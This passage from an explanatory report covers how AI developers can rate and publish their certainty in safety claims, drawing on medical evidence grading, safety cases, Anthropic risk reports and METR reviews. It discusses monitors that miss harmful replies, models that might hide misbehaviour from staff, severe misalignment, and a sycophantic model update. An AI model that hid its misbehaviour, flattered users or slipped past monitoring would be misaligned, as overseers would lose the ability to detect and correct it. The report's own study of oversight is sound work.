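Supporting Claim C is as hard as refuting it. Even if the model had no effect, the company would need about 750,000 people in each group for an 80% chance that the confidence interval would exclude a rise of 0.1 point or more. With 8,200 in each group, it could hope to show only that any rise was below 1 point, which would still allow almost 100,000 additional cases.

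The company has plenty of users to study, but it would struggle to find non-users who are similar enough. It would be looking for a rise from 5% to only 5.1%. If the people who chose the model were slightly lonelier or poorer than those who didn't, their rate might have been 5.1% anyway, and the company would report a harm that the model had not caused. A difference in the other direction could hide a real harm. Studying more people would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

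Random assignment would remove the bias. The company could pick 1.5 million people at random and make half of them wait a year for access. But many of those waiting would use a competitor's chatbot, which would turn the study into a comparison of two products. The model might also be close to retirement by the time the results arrived.

The company has run no such study, and none of the trials described above measured the outcome in Claim C. The claim therefore gets no rating rather than "very low", which would wrongly imply that a reviewer had some evidence to assess.

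### Early indicators

A company that can't follow users long enough to see harms that build up slowly may instead measure a surrogate outcome that appears sooner. OpenAI did this when it relied on users' approval of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Colonoscopy relies on a chain of surrogate measures, each of which saves time but adds some doubt. Patients care about cancer, which takes years to appear. Doctors who find more adenomas have fewer patients who later develop cancer, so hospitals track adenoma detection. Confirming an adenoma requires a laboratory, so Norway's registry instead counts procedures that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a figure that tends to rise and fall with adenoma detection.

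*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight warning signs that software can detect in a chatbot's replies. They include claiming to have emotions, urging the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, and presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. On average across the eight signs, the best detector found 76% of the cases that a human had labelled, and 86% of its detections were correct. Akpinar and colleagues say that a detection does not show harm to the user. They did not test whether people who receive more of these replies become more dependent, so the signs are candidate surrogates that have not yet been validated.

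Health assessors disagree about how much validation a surrogate needs. Ivandic (2014), in *Requirements for benefit assessment in Germany and England*, compared the 2013 rules of Germany's IQWiG and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). IQWiG usually required a meta-analysis of trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome patients care about. The treatment effects on the two had to be closely correlated, in similar patients and with similar treatments. When IQWiG examined 21 validation studies in breast and colon cancer, it found no valid surrogate. NICE accepted a surrogate if it correlated strongly and consistently with the final outcome, or if the treatment's effect on the surrogate was large, precise and lasting. For new treatments, validation could wait until more data were available.

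By IQWiG's standard, a developer would need several randomised comparisons between versions of a model, each lasting about a year. If versions that encouraged reliance less often also produced fewer dependent users, by a predictable amount, the developer could judge the next version by how often its replies encouraged reliance. A correlation among users of one version would not be enough. For example, dependent users probably send more messages than others, but a daily limit on messages might not make them less dependent. Even a validated indicator could fail for a model with a new feature, such as a voice or a long memory.

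The time each person spends with a chatbot is the easiest indicator to collect, because companies already record it, but it may be the wrong one. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, daily use did not predict who would benefit from stopping. Worrying results from an unvalidated indicator are still a reason to investigate, but reassuring results should count for little.

### Projecting beyond the data

Another option is to extend the results with a mathematical model, which NICE expects when trials are too short. Its assessments should cover the whole period in which treatments are likely to differ, which can be a patient's lifetime. Manufacturers also have to vary their assumptions to show how much the results depend on them. According to Ivandic, IQWiG did not extrapolate from short-term to long-term results, even when no long-term data existed.

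IQWiG's current methods set no single minimum length for a study. For chronic diseases, IQWiG usually considers short studies unsuitable for a complete assessment, because benefits and harms may arise at different times. If patients need treatment for years, it wants studies that last for years. Its assessors generally take the minimum duration from regulators' guidelines but may depart from it if they give a reason, such as the lack of a suitable alternative to a new treatment. They also accept that a short study can answer some individual questions. By this standard, the follow-up for Claim B is evidence about dependence at six months but leaves open the question about twelve months.

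The two countries' payment systems may explain part of the disagreement. When Ivandic wrote, German insurers paid for a new drug as soon as regulators approved it, whatever IQWiG concluded. In England, payment depended on NICE's assessment, so a refusal to look beyond the trials could have kept a good drug from patients. An AI developer that declines to draw a conclusion can still release the model, which is closer to the German situation. A school that must choose between two chatbots this month is in a position more like England's and might find a rough projection useful.

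A very simple projection for Claim B can start from the six-month result, when 16 of the 800 remaining users (2%) were dependent. If none was dependent at the start, the rate after twelve months depends on how quickly new cases appear and how many people recover.

| Assumption about months 7 to 12 | Dependent after 12 months |
|---|---|
| No new cases, and nobody recovers | 2.0% |
| New cases appear half as fast as before, and nobody recovers | 3.0% |
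| New cases appear as fast as before, and half of the early cases recover | 3.0% |
| New cases appear as fast as before, and nobody recovers | 4.0% |
| New cases appear twice as fast as before, and nobody recovers | 5.9% |

The threshold is 3%, so the claim holds comfortably only if dependence mostly develops early or often passes. Either could be true, but the company has no data on them. Questioning users after three months as well would have given it some evidence of whether new cases were slowing. If 15 of the 16 had already been dependent by then, a slowdown would be fairly plausible, but if only four had been, new cases would have been appearing faster over time.

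*GRADE Guidelines 30*, by Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, explains how to rate such projections. Reviewers check for the same problems as in other evidence, including bias, indirectness and imprecision, and judge whether the mathematical model is credible. They rate the certainty of each input separately. The inputs as a whole can be rated no higher than the least certain one to which the result is sensitive, however sophisticated the calculation.

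The word "sensitive" matters because some guesses make no difference to the conclusion. If only 0.2% of users had been dependent after six months, new cases would have to appear 14 times as fast in the second half of the year to reach 3%, so a reviewer could accept great uncertainty about the pace. If 2% had been dependent, whether Claim B is true would depend on how fast new cases appeared, and the company's figure for that is an assumption.

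The projection therefore has very low certainty and can't improve the rating for Claim B. The company should still publish all five rows, since showing only the first would let it choose the result. It can't make a projection for Claim C because it has no early result to project from.

Claim B's rating had already fallen to very low because of the 200 missing users. The reviewer still had to judge indirectness, and the follow-up covered an older model for only half of the twelve months. That justifies lowering the rating by at least one level, but very low is the lowest rating in GRADE. Even if all 1,000 users had completed the study, indirectness would have lowered the rating from low to very low.

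## Combining the ratings into one statement of confidence

The company in the example has low certainty for Claim A, very low certainty for Claim B and no rating for Claim C. A school has to decide yes or no on a chatbot, so its head teacher may well want one rating instead of three. The usual ways of combining ratings give different answers, and some of them leave out Claim C.

### Lowest rating, average or joint judgement

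GRADE users who need a single rating for a decision normally take the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to that decision. Software engineers sometimes do the same. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) cites the ML Test Score, a set of 28 tests for machine-learning systems. The overall score is the lowest of four section scores, so a team can't make up for neglecting one section by doing well in the others.

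In the example, Claim B has the lowest rating, "very low", but Claim C has no rating. The company should therefore report that it can't give an overall rating, and that the lower of its two ratings is "very low".

Under this rule, many improvements don't change the overall result. For example, if the company replayed 3 million conversations without a harmful reply, Claim A would rise to moderate but the overall result would stay the same. The result also depends on who decides which outcomes are critical. A company could improve the result by declaring that emotional dependence isn't critical, so it should settle the list of critical outcomes before it rates anything.

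An average is much easier to manipulate. Suppose the company gives 4 points for high certainty, 3 for moderate, 2 for low and 1 for very low.

| Claims in the average | Average |
|---|---|
| A and B, with C left out | 1.5 |
| A, B and C, after a poor study earns C a "very low" | 1.3 |
| A, B and three minor claims rated high, with C left out | 3.0 |

If Claim C is left out, the average is the same as if nobody had thought of it. A poor study of Claim C would lower the average, so the company would get a higher average by not studying it. The company could also raise the average to "moderate" by adding three claims about minor faults that are easy to count, such as swearing or broken links, without learning anything more about self-harm or dependence.

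Weighting the ratings helps only a little. Naik and colleagues describe the OpenSSF Scorecard, which averages the scores from automated security checks on a piece of software and gives more weight to greater risks. Weighting would make the minor claims count for less, but it couldn't account for unrated claims, which have no score to weight.

ICER's reviewers make a joint judgement instead, so they can notice a gap that a formula would miss. They would probably rate the model "I" (insufficient), because nobody can rule out a net harm while Claim C is unstudied. As with the migraine tablet, the rating wouldn't show the source of the doubt.

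### Multiplying probabilities

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a reviewer gives each part of the argument a probability, the reviewer can use simple arithmetic to calculate a probability for the whole.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used Assurance 2.0, a method described by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to try combining the ratings for an argument about cyberattacks. Reviewers first check that the smaller claims would establish the main claim if they were all true. They assign probabilities only after that, starting with the claims that rest directly on evidence.

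The main claim in their example is that if someone uses the model for a new type of cyberattack, the developer will detect this and take the model offline within 7 days. It depends on three smaller claims:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day.
- Staff update the safety case within 5 more days.
- They take the model offline within 1 day after that.

Each of the three smaller claims needs two probabilities, one for how well the evidence supports it and one for whether this is the right sort of evidence. A seventh covers the step from those claims to the main one.

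Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the seven probabilities. The product method multiplies them. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts (1 minus each probability) and subtracts the total from 1.

| Confidence in each of the seven parts | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

To be 95% confident in the main claim, a reviewer has to be about 99.3% confident in each of the argument's seven parts, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues expect that to be extremely difficult for any of the parts, and the argument is only a small piece of a much larger safety case. They used illustrative figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence and assumed some doubt about the other four parts, which gave a product of only 20%. The sum-of-doubts method gave a figure below zero, which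 they rounded up to zero.

Both methods assume that the main claim is true only if every part is true. The product method also assumes that the parts are independent, which Barrett and colleagues think is unrealistic here, because the same team and budget may support monitoring, updating and shutdown. They list independence as an assumption of the sum-of-doubts method too, but that method doesn't need it, because the chance that at least one part is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

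If the parts tend to be right or wrong together, the product is too low. With seven parts at 95%, the true figure could be anywhere from 65%, if no two parts are ever wrong at the same time, to 95%, if they are always wrong together. When every part has to be true, confidence in all of them together can't exceed confidence in the weakest. GRADE's ratings aren't probabilities, but the same logic suggests that taking the lowest rating isn't harsh.

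A more awkward problem is that a careful argument gets a lower figure than a careless one, because every new part that is in any doubt reduces the total. A developer who spells out ten assumptions will do worse than one who mentions three. Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers adjust the figures by hand to correct for this, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to compare.

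Someone also has to estimate the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert estimates, using language models as the experts. Outsiders can reproduce this process more easily, but the estimates can still be wrong.

In the invented example, the company cannot multiply the probabilities of the three claims because it has no estimate for Claim C. The cautious prior discussed earlier gave Claim A a probability of 57%, but there is no comparable basis for a figure for Claim C. Leaving Claim C out of the product would be the same as giving it a probability of 100%, and entering 50% would present ignorance as an estimate. The company can conclude only that the probability of all three claims being true is at most 57%.

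Barrett and colleagues also note that a developer can gain confidence in a claim by weakening it. The company has low certainty that its model will encourage self-harm in at most 1 conversation in a million. The 300,000 clean conversations are enough for moderate certainty in a limit of 2 in 100,000. But that limit would allow 20,000 such conversations a year, which few readers would find reassuring.

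*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) raises a more basic objection to safety cases for advanced AI. In established industries, engineers develop the safety case from the start of design until the product is retired. Safety cases for AI are mostly arguments, made at release, that a model is safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can become "paper safety", an exercise in approving a decision already made. They also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues took their example from, because one of its main claims rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Assigning precise probabilities to the claims in a safety case does not fix faulty logic.

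### Independent lines of argument

Confidence falls so quickly in the cyberattack example because the main claim depends on every part being true. The calculation is different if a developer has two separate arguments, either of which would be enough to support the claim.

Suppose two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound. The chance that both are unsound is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so confidence in the claim should be at least 96%. If each argument has seven parts, reaching 95% overall takes about 96.4% confidence in each part, compared with 99.3% for a single seven-part argument. That is still demanding, but it allows a developer about five times as much doubt about each part.

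Much of this gain disappears if the arguments share a weak point. Suppose both rely on the same automated grader, which has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. If each argument still has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 89%, and adding more arguments that use the grader could not raise it above 90%. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest giving extra credit for a second argument only when it relies on a sufficiently different mechanism.

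Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August contains a real case. One of its claims is that severe misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is "very unlikely" to be both present in most situations and unknown to the company. Four lines of evidence support it:

| Line of evidence | How unlikely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
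| Experience with training designed to cause problems | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models actually received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment | Unlikely |

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four lines of evidence supports alone, which can be valid if the lines are independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the model is misaligned, and each result is three times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. One line reduces the probability of misalignment to 25%, and four independent lines reduce it to about 1%. On the IPCC's scale, that moves misalignment from "unlikely" to "very unlikely". If the four lines were fully redundant, the probability would stay at 25%.

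Anthropic's four lines probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the new ones both depend on staff noticing misbehaviour, so a model that could hide its misbehaviour would weaken both. Anthropic separately claims that its models are unlikely to have a strong ability to do this, and the report lists the possibility that they do as a limitation. The rating for misalignment therefore depends heavily on that claim.

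### From "very low" to "low"

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the overall risk of a misaligned model contributing substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 kept "very low". The August report, which covers the period to July 15, changed the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

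The cybersecurity incidents made the evidence less certain, and Anthropic reported this as a rise in the risk. According to the August report, the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low".

This is defensible because greater doubt about the evidence does increase the expected risk. Suppose a company is 90% sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that its evidence is misleading and the true figure is 1 in 100. The average, weighted by those probabilities, is about 1 in 900. But a reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether Anthropic observed worse behaviour or came to trust its tests less. The first would call for changes to the model and the second for better tests.

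The same difficulty affects the report's rating for automated research, the risk that AI models take over research and development with catastrophic results. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the rating as still "low" but held with noticeably less conviction, because Anthropic's best tests had become too easy for its models. But METR, an independent evaluator, gives the February conclusion as "very low". If careful readers can't agree whether a rating has changed, Anthropic should print the old and new ratings side by side and state how certain it is of each.

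Another rating changed because a safeguard had not been working as expected. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not cover the contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had missed the gap and revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after the fact. Before the gap was known, a reviewer doing a calculation like the one for cyberattacks would probably have put the chance that the filters were on close to 100%.

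### A plausible conclusion with inadequate evidence

Outside reviewers can accept a developer's conclusion and still reject the reasons given for it. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The review examined Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

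METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, question wording and coarse answer options. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that a model might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it, a possibility that Anthropic's argument left out.

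METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that became available only after the release, from its own tests of the model and from the absence of public reports that anyone had used it to automate a key field of research. On release day, a fair statement might have been that the risk was probably very low and the certainty of evidence was low.

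In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that Anthropic was probably right to rate the risk as low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

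A confidence statement should give the main reason for a rating as well as the rating itself, because the reason determines how long the rating will last. A model rated "low risk" may be safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, in which case the next model may not be safe. Or it may be safe because its training gave it good aims, in which case there is at least some reason to hope that similar training will work again.

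Readers also need to know what a reviewer was allowed to see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. METR had much more access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published in November. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer that quoted only METR's agreement that the risk was low would omit the finding most relevant to its next model.

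### Publishing the evidence level beside the rating

AgentStripes, a scoring system that Naik and colleagues published in October 2026, records ratings separately from the evidence for them. It assesses how well engineers have built a particular version of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with a language model. It covers 40 capabilities, such as preventing a task from running forever and protecting passwords. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and a second mark for its evidence, which ranges from only a description in the documentation to an independent test.

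The results then determine a level from 0 to 7 stripes. The agent earns one stripe for every 12.5 points of its weighted score, but it must also meet minimum requirements for each level. Even with a high score, it can't earn more than two stripes unless someone has shown its safety features working in actual runs.

Naik and colleagues applied the system to 30 public agents, using only their code and documentation. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. They reported the level of the other 12 as undetermined, because the language models acting as judges had not seen the necessary files. This is a good precedent for leaving Claim C unrated, since a low score or a blank space would have misdescribed those 12 agents.

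When the judges rated the same evidence again, they gave the same level in 27 of 30 cases. When Naik and colleagues changed which evidence the judges saw, the level stayed the same in only 11 of 22. A developer that chooses what its reviewers see can therefore greatly affect the result, which is a strong reason to list the evidence beside every rating. The system still needs validation, and Naik and colleagues revised its rules after seeing the first results.

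### Whether safety frameworks imply too much confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers' policies convey more certainty than anyone has. They examined policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the policies stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described how to assign probabilities to its risks.

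Collman and colleagues show the effect of wording by adding missing qualifiers to the companies' own sentences. Where Anthropic wrote that its standard safeguards were appropriate for all its current models, they add "we believe". Where Google DeepMind wrote of models that "pose" severe risks, they add "we assess to" before "pose". Without such phrases, a test result reads like a fact about the model, though a test can miss an ability that appears later.

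Collman and colleagues also object that listing known dangers is different from estimating the total danger. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that highly persuasive models might be a risk, but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood risk may still be large. They want companies to publish numerical estimates, even if these are guesses, as NASA does for catastrophic failures, and to include risks that nobody has identified. They answer the objection that critics would attack the numbers by saying that this is largely the purpose of publishing them.

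Part of the reply is that the policies they examined date from March 2025 or earlier, and practice has since changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic now plans a risk report every three to six months and intends to work towards outside review. He was sceptical at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits the company with disclosing a lot in the August edition that it did not have to, some of it alarming. However, Anthropic can still change the policy at any time.

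A developer that announced a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would sound as if it had measured the risk. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to justify a figure even for a seven-part argument, and they report that Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt whether reliable absolute figures are often possible. A rating of "very low certainty" conveys this doubt without inventing a number. It is also close to the recommendation by Collman and colleagues that an assessment should show high uncertainty where understanding is poor.

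This reply works only if the developer publishes low ratings and states which harms it has not studied. It doesn't work for a policy that gives neither numbers nor levels of certainty. It also doesn't solve the problem of unidentified harms, which no rating of individual claims can cover. The company in the example should at least say that its statement covers only three harms.

### The finished statement

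With the example's figures, the company could publish this on release day:

> This statement covers the version of the model released today, with all its safeguards switched on. We expect 10 million users and 1 billion conversations in the first year. We have assessed only three possible harms. The first is **encouragement of self-harm**, which we rate as low certainty. The model may meet our limit of 1 such conversation in a million, but we have not shown that it does. We replayed 300,000 past conversations and found no such reply, but a model that broke the limit could easily have produced the same result. The true rate could be as high as about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 conversations in the first year. The second is **emotional dependence**, which we rate as very low certainty. We are very uncertain whether at most 3% of regular users will be dependent after 12 months. We followed 1,000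 users of our previous model for six months, and 16 of the 800 who finished (2%) were dependent. We do not know how the other 200 fared, and nobody has used the new model for a year. The third is the **effect on users as a group**, which we have not rated. About 5% of users would have the bad outcome each year anyway, and we do not know whether the model will raise this by less than our limit of 0.1 percentage point, which is equivalent to 10,000 people. We could have compared users of our previous model with similar people who did not use it, but we did not. We give no overall rating because we have no evidence about this third harm. We rated the evidence ourselves, and nobody outside the company has checked our ratings.

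A real company would name the outcome in the fourth paragraph and link each rating to the full results. For executives, Barrett and colleagues recommend using pictures instead of text to show confidence where possible. In a colour-coded chart, the third harm would need its own mark, such as a box labelled "not studied", because readers can easily take an empty space to mean there is no problem.

A vaguer company might write this instead:

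> We have tested the model extensively and believe it is safe for everyday use. No AI system is perfect, and we will continue to monitor for problems.

This statement names no harm, limit or period, so nothing that happens in the following year could show it to be wrong. It would fit a model that encouraged self-harm in 100 conversations as well as one that did so in 100,000. Its second sentence is true of every model ever released. A buyer couldn't tell from the statement whether the company had studied dependence.

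An overconfident version is harder to spot, because most of it is accurate:

> In 300,000 test conversations, the model never encouraged self-harm. Only 2% of users become dependent, well within our limit of 3%. We have found no evidence of wider harm. We are therefore highly confident that the model is safe.

| Statement | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Never encouraged self-harm" | A model with three times the permitted rate would have a 41% chance of the same result |
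| "Only 2% of users become dependent" | The figure describes people who used an older model for six months and stayed in the study |
| "No evidence of wider harm" | Nobody has looked for any |
| "Highly confident that the model is safe" | The best of the company's ratings is low, and "safe" has no threshold |

Both figures came from real tests, as a journalist could confirm from the company's records. The company's errors were leaving out the limit for self-harm, the older model and the 200 missing users, and drawing a conclusion that none of its ratings supports.

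## Revising the statement after release

Even an accurate statement describes only what the company knew on release day. A month later, the company will have records of far more conversations than the 300,000 it replayed, and it may have changed the model. It should therefore publish the original ratings with an expiry date, a list of the data it will collect, and the results that would change each rating.

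### Expiry dates and conditions

An expiry date makes a rating lapse unless the company renews it, so an old rating doesn't stay in force until someone decides to remove it. Three months seems sensible for a chat model. A year would be too long, since OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT after about four months.

The company in the example could publish these terms on release day:

| | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
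|---|---|---|---|
| Data to collect | Harmful replies in real use, and the share that monitors miss | Questionnaires for 2,000 regular users of the new model after 3, 6 and 12 months | A comparison of the predecessor's users with similar non-users |
| First review | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 3 months |
| Raises the rating | An upper limit on the true rate below 1 in a million | Few dropouts, and a confidence interval entirely below 3% at 12 months | Any usable comparison, which would give the claim its first rating |
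| Lowers the rating | A common new use that the replayed conversations did not include | Nothing, because it is already very low | Nothing, because there is no rating yet |
| Overturns the claim | A best estimate above 1 in a million | A best estimate above 3% | A best estimate of a rise of 0.1 percentage point or more |

If a result overturns a claim, the company has to rate its certainty that the harm is above the threshold. Setting these terms in advance also lets the company check whether a planned study is large enough. If 2% of 2,000 users were dependent, the confidence interval would run from about 1.4% to 2.7%, so the study could support Claim B. With 1,000 users, the upper end would be about 3.1%, just over the threshold.

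Some changes should void a rating before it expires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the model. It also recommends that each certification define which changes are large enough to require a new review. For Claim A, these would include retraining the model or switching off the self-harm filter. For Claim B, they would include adding a voice or long-term memory, since either could make users more attached to the model.

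After each small update, the company could replay the same 300,000 conversations and keep the rating for Claim A if the results didn't change. Voiding every rating after each update would leave the company with no valid statement for much of the year. Replaying conversations wouldn't work for Claim B, which needs real users.

### Conditional approval in medicine

Drug regulators have long made temporary decisions. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) can recommend a medicine on incomplete data if the medical need is urgent, the benefits outweigh the risks and the manufacturer commits to collecting the missing data. According to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, this conditional authorisation lasts one year, and regulators renew it annually until the data confirm the effect. EMA's *Key Achievements in 2025* lists eight medicines that the agency recommended on these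 terms that year.

In England, NICE can recommend "managed access", which *An evaluation of managed access agreements in England based on stakeholder experience* describes as time-limited use of a promising medicine while more evidence is collected on whether it is worth its cost. The Cancer Drugs Fund works this way. *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability* (Paul, Wakefield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 138 appraisals of cancer drugs from 2016 to 2024. The most common uncertainty was immature survival data, meaning that researchers had not yet followed patients for long enough. Claim B is also based on too short a period of observation.

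*How are health technology assessment bodies responding to the assessment challenges* notes that NICE's agreements normally rely on ongoing trials and existing health service data. This saves time, but it generally adds no outcomes beyond those already being measured. An AI developer that relied on its usage logs would have the same problem, because logs record how long people talk to a chatbot but not whether they are lonely.

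In Germany, the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides what public health insurance covers, can order the manufacturers of certain drugs, including those for rare diseases, to run a new study using data from routine practice. IQWiG first works out which questions the approval trials left open and whether a study could answer them. The manufacturer then submits interim results at regular intervals. At each check, the study can continue, change, stop because it has no realistic chance of producing an answer, or end early because the data are already sufficient. The drug goes through a new assessment at the deadline.

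Because the groups in these non-randomised studies may differ in hidden ways, IQWiG recognises a benefit only if the whole confidence interval lies beyond a stricter threshold than usual. The company would need a similar margin if it compared users with non-users for Claim C. If it reserved half of the permitted 0.1 percentage point for hidden differences, it would need about 3 million people in each group instead of 750,000.

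The German system's first case was Zolgensma, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy. The drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief reports that the manufacturer had submitted no usable data comparing it with the existing drug nusinersen, so the G-BA credited it with no added benefit for the time being. According to G-BA's *Anwendungsbegleitende Datenerhebung und Beschränkung der Versorgungsbefugnis*, the consultation began in July 2020, data collection began in February 2022, and the new assessment is due in July 2027. At the interim check 54 months after its decision, G-BA (2025) was still requiring changes to the planned analysis.

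The order of events is a good model for AI, because the manufacturer gets no credit for a benefit until it has the data. But a seven-year timetable would be useless, because Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4 through its API for less than a sixth of that time.

### How often the promised studies arrive

Drug manufacturers often finish these follow-up trials late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) covers drugs that the FDA approved by its accelerated route between 2012 and 2021. The FDA allowed a median of 3.5 years for the follow-up trials. Of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021, 54 were late. Manufacturers had met the requirement for 27 of these, typically a year after the deadline, and had withdrawn the drug's approved use in 3 cases. The other 24 trials were unfinished and typically 1.8 years overdue.

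A few delays are much longer. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found four applications whose trials were between 5 and nearly 12 years late.

The record was no better for a small group of cancer drugs in Europe. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* reports that by December 2018, after a median of 6.6 years, manufacturers had met every obligation on time for only one of 12 approvals. Six approvals still had open obligations, all behind schedule.

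Some studies required after a drug's approval never take place. According to *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*, the FDA had required 52 studies to confirm that certain promising drugs worked. By January 2024, manufacturers had fulfilled 26 of the requirements and had not started 7. The FDA had dropped another 6 because the studies were no longer feasible or would not have produced useful data.

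*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed 166 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 30 had ended in withdrawal and 34 were still open. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. It was also faster for drugs whose confirmatory trials showed a large benefit, taking 2.3 years compared with 3.9. Tibau and colleagues therefore regard a delay as a warning sign.

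A developer should start its follow-up study before release, perhaps with the people in a limited trial. If the results are overdue when a rating expires, the developer shouldn't renew the rating on a promise to deliver them, because the buyer still lacks the data even if the delay has an innocent cause.

### Updating Claim A after a month

Claim A needs much less time. At the expected volume of use, the model will have had 80 million conversations after 29 days. Suppose automated monitors flag suspicious replies, and human reviewers confirm that 20 of them encouraged self-harm.

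The monitors caught 20 cases, or 0.25 per million conversations, which is a quarter of the permitted rate. But the true number of cases is 20 divided by the share that the monitors catch.

| Share of harmful replies caught | Estimated true number | Rate per million conversations | Claim A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0.25 | Holds |
| 50% | 40 | 0.5 | Holds |
| 25% | 80 | 1.0 | Exactly at the threshold |
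| 10% | 200 | 2.5 | Fails |

The claim fails if the monitors catch fewer than a quarter of all cases. The count therefore means little until the company measures the detection rate. A company with poor monitors would look safer than one with good monitors, because it would confirm fewer cases.

Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations is unlikely to find rare cases that the monitors missed. If the monitors missed 20 cases in 80 million conversations, a team that read 100,000 of those conversations would have about a 2.5% chance of finding at least one.

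The company could instead plant 200 replies that experts agree are harmful among the conversations going to the monitors. If the monitors caught 100, the detection rate would be 50%, with a confidence interval of about 43% to 57%. The main weakness is that planted replies may be easier to spot than real ones, so they should include subtle cases as well as explicit encouragement.

User reports are another way to check the monitors' detection rate. If users independently reported 12 harmful replies and the monitors had already caught 6 of them, the estimate would again be 50%. But 12 reports are too few to support the claim, because the confidence interval would run from about 21% to 79%, and the claim would fail at 21%. Users and monitors may also notice the same obvious cases, which would make the detection rate look higher than it is.

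Chance also affects the count. With 20 confirmed cases, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 29. At 43%, the lowest plausible detection rate from the planted replies, the true rate could be up to about 0.85 per million. That is below the threshold, so the company could raise its confidence in Claim A from low to moderate. It shouldn't raise it to high yet, because the planted replies may not resemble real ones and eleven months of the claim's first year remain. If the estimate of 40 cases is right, the claim would fail only if the rate in the remaining 920 million conversations were about twice the rate so far. A widely shared prompt that defeats the model's safeguards could cause such an increase.

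The company could then publish this update:

> We have raised our certainty rating for **encouragement of self-harm** from low to moderate. In the first 80 million conversations, we confirmed 20 harmful replies. Our monitors caught half of the harmful replies we planted to test them, so we estimate there were about 40, or 0.5 per million conversations. The true rate is probably no higher than 0.85 per million, which is below our limit of 1. This rating expires in three months.

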